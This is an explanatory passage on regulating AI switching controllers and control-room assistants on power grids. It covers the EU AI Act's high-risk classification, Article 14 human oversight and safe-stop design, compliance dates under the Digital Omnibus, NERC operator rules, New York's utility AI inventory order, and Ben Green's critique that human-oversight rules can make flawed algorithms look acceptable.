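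The same controller is harder to classify if the vendor sells it to cut congestion costs. The draft excludes software that only optimises, but a wrong switching action could endanger people whatever the vendor's purpose, so the controller might still meet the Act's test for dangerous failures. However, the draft's list of safety functions for infrastructure seems to leave few cases where that test could apply.

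Assessors should also consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. Relays are a good backup against a burnt-out line but a poor one against a cascade, because each relay protects its own line. In Ohio, the relays spread the blackout while working as designed. So a vendor can't show that its controller is never the last safeguard just by pointing out that every high-voltage line has relays.

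The guidelines missed their deadline of 2 February 2026, and the draft is not legally binding, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Consultation closed on 23 June, and the Commission's web page still refers to a draft. Some engineers assume that the Act applies more widely than the draft suggests. Picault and Goubet, for example, treat human oversight as a legal requirement for their grid-study agents at RTE, though many such agents might not be high-risk under the draft.

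### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The vendor builds the oversight features into the product or tells the buyer what to set up. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

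As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

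A safe stop takes careful engineering for a controller that switches power lines. The controller might open one line and then, over the next minute, lower a power station's output to suit the new layout. An operator who stops it after ten seconds may leave the remaining lines overloaded. A safe stop would have to finish the sequence or undo it, and the designers would need to work out in advance which is safer at each point.

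Article 14's list does not include approving each action before it happens. Oversight has to match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so the Act allows for systems that act by themselves. A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14, and direct control within fixed limits perhaps can too, if someone can notice trouble and stop the system in time. If harm would follow within two seconds, a stop button offers little protection, and the oversight would be hard to call effective.

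The rule on automation bias is the weakest item on the list. It requires the vendor to help overseers remain aware of this bias, particularly when the AI gives information or recommendations. But an operator who is aware of it can still approve a bad plan. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not explicitly require anyone to measure that share.

The Act requires a second person to check an AI system's output only for *remote biometric identification*, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act has no similar rule for electricity, but a utility could still require two people to approve its most dangerous switching actions, as an airline requires two pilots to confirm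 a change of altitude.

### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

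High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including electricity supply, are now due to come under the rules on 2 December 2027. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as radio equipment, follows on 2 August 2028. A control-room assistant or switching controller would normally fall under the earlier date.

A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the December 2027 deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. The full rules apply only once the design changes significantly. This gives vendors an incentive to launch a controller before the deadline and then avoid improving it. It is unclear whether retraining a neural network on a year of new grid data would count as a design change.

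Vendors do not yet have an official standard for effective oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. A company that follows these standards will be legally presumed to comply.

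Once the rules apply, vendors of high-risk systems will have to report any *serious incident*, but the Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as one only if it is "serious and irreversible". A blackout that ended within a day might not qualify unless it caused a death or serious damage to property, so regulators may learn less from failures.

### The United States regulates the operator more than the AI

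In North America, the main legal safeguard is NERC's standard PER-003, which requires companies to fill the control-room positions that keep the high-voltage grid reliable with people who hold a NERC certificate. A company could not meet this rule by replacing those operators with software. Another standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to act to keep their part of the grid reliable, either directly or by giving instructions that others must normally obey.

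These standards don't require a person to approve every action either. The certificate covers subjects such as emergency operations and voltage control, but it does not show that an operator can tell when an AI's recommendation is wrong. US agencies' published advice on AI in control networks, including the December 2025 guidance, is voluntary.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies for managing it. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the regulator is concerned about hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and will compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

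The New York order covers more systems than the EU's high-risk rules but requires much less for each one. Its inventory must include demand forecasting systems and customer-service chatbots. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting possible equipment problems. The order does not require a stop button or a trained overseer, though the inventory could help identify systems that need them.

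### Do oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. They often miss an algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right. Oversight rules then create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is nominally in charge, and when something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

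A hypothetical example shows how this could happen on a grid. A regulator rejects a system that recommends a dangerous action 1 time in 1,000. The vendor adds an approval step and claims that operators will catch 90% of the errors, which would reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000, and the regulator accepts the system. If operators actually catch only 30%, the rate is about 1 in 1,400. The system is slightly safer with the approval step, but without it the regulator would have kept the system out of service.

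The best reply is that the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 presents oversight mainly as protection against the risks that remain. Grid operators may also be better placed to check an AI's output than the officials Green had in mind. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was right, but an operator can test a switching plan in a power-flow simulation before approving it, and see within seconds of carrying it out whether the line loadings have changed as predicted. Even an operator who misses many individual errors can switch off an AI that is clearly going wrong and run the grid without it.

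This reply works best for obvious errors and slow decisions. It is much weaker when the simulation uses the same mistaken model of the grid as the AI, or when the operator has only a few seconds. It also does not cover systems that the Commission's draft leaves outside the high-risk class, whose users may still cite the operator as the safeguard.

Green would still let people take part in decisions, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Agencies would then submit that case to public review. A utility could supply such evidence by testing how often its operators catch planted errors, and the regulator could base its decision on that measured rate instead of the vendor's estimate.
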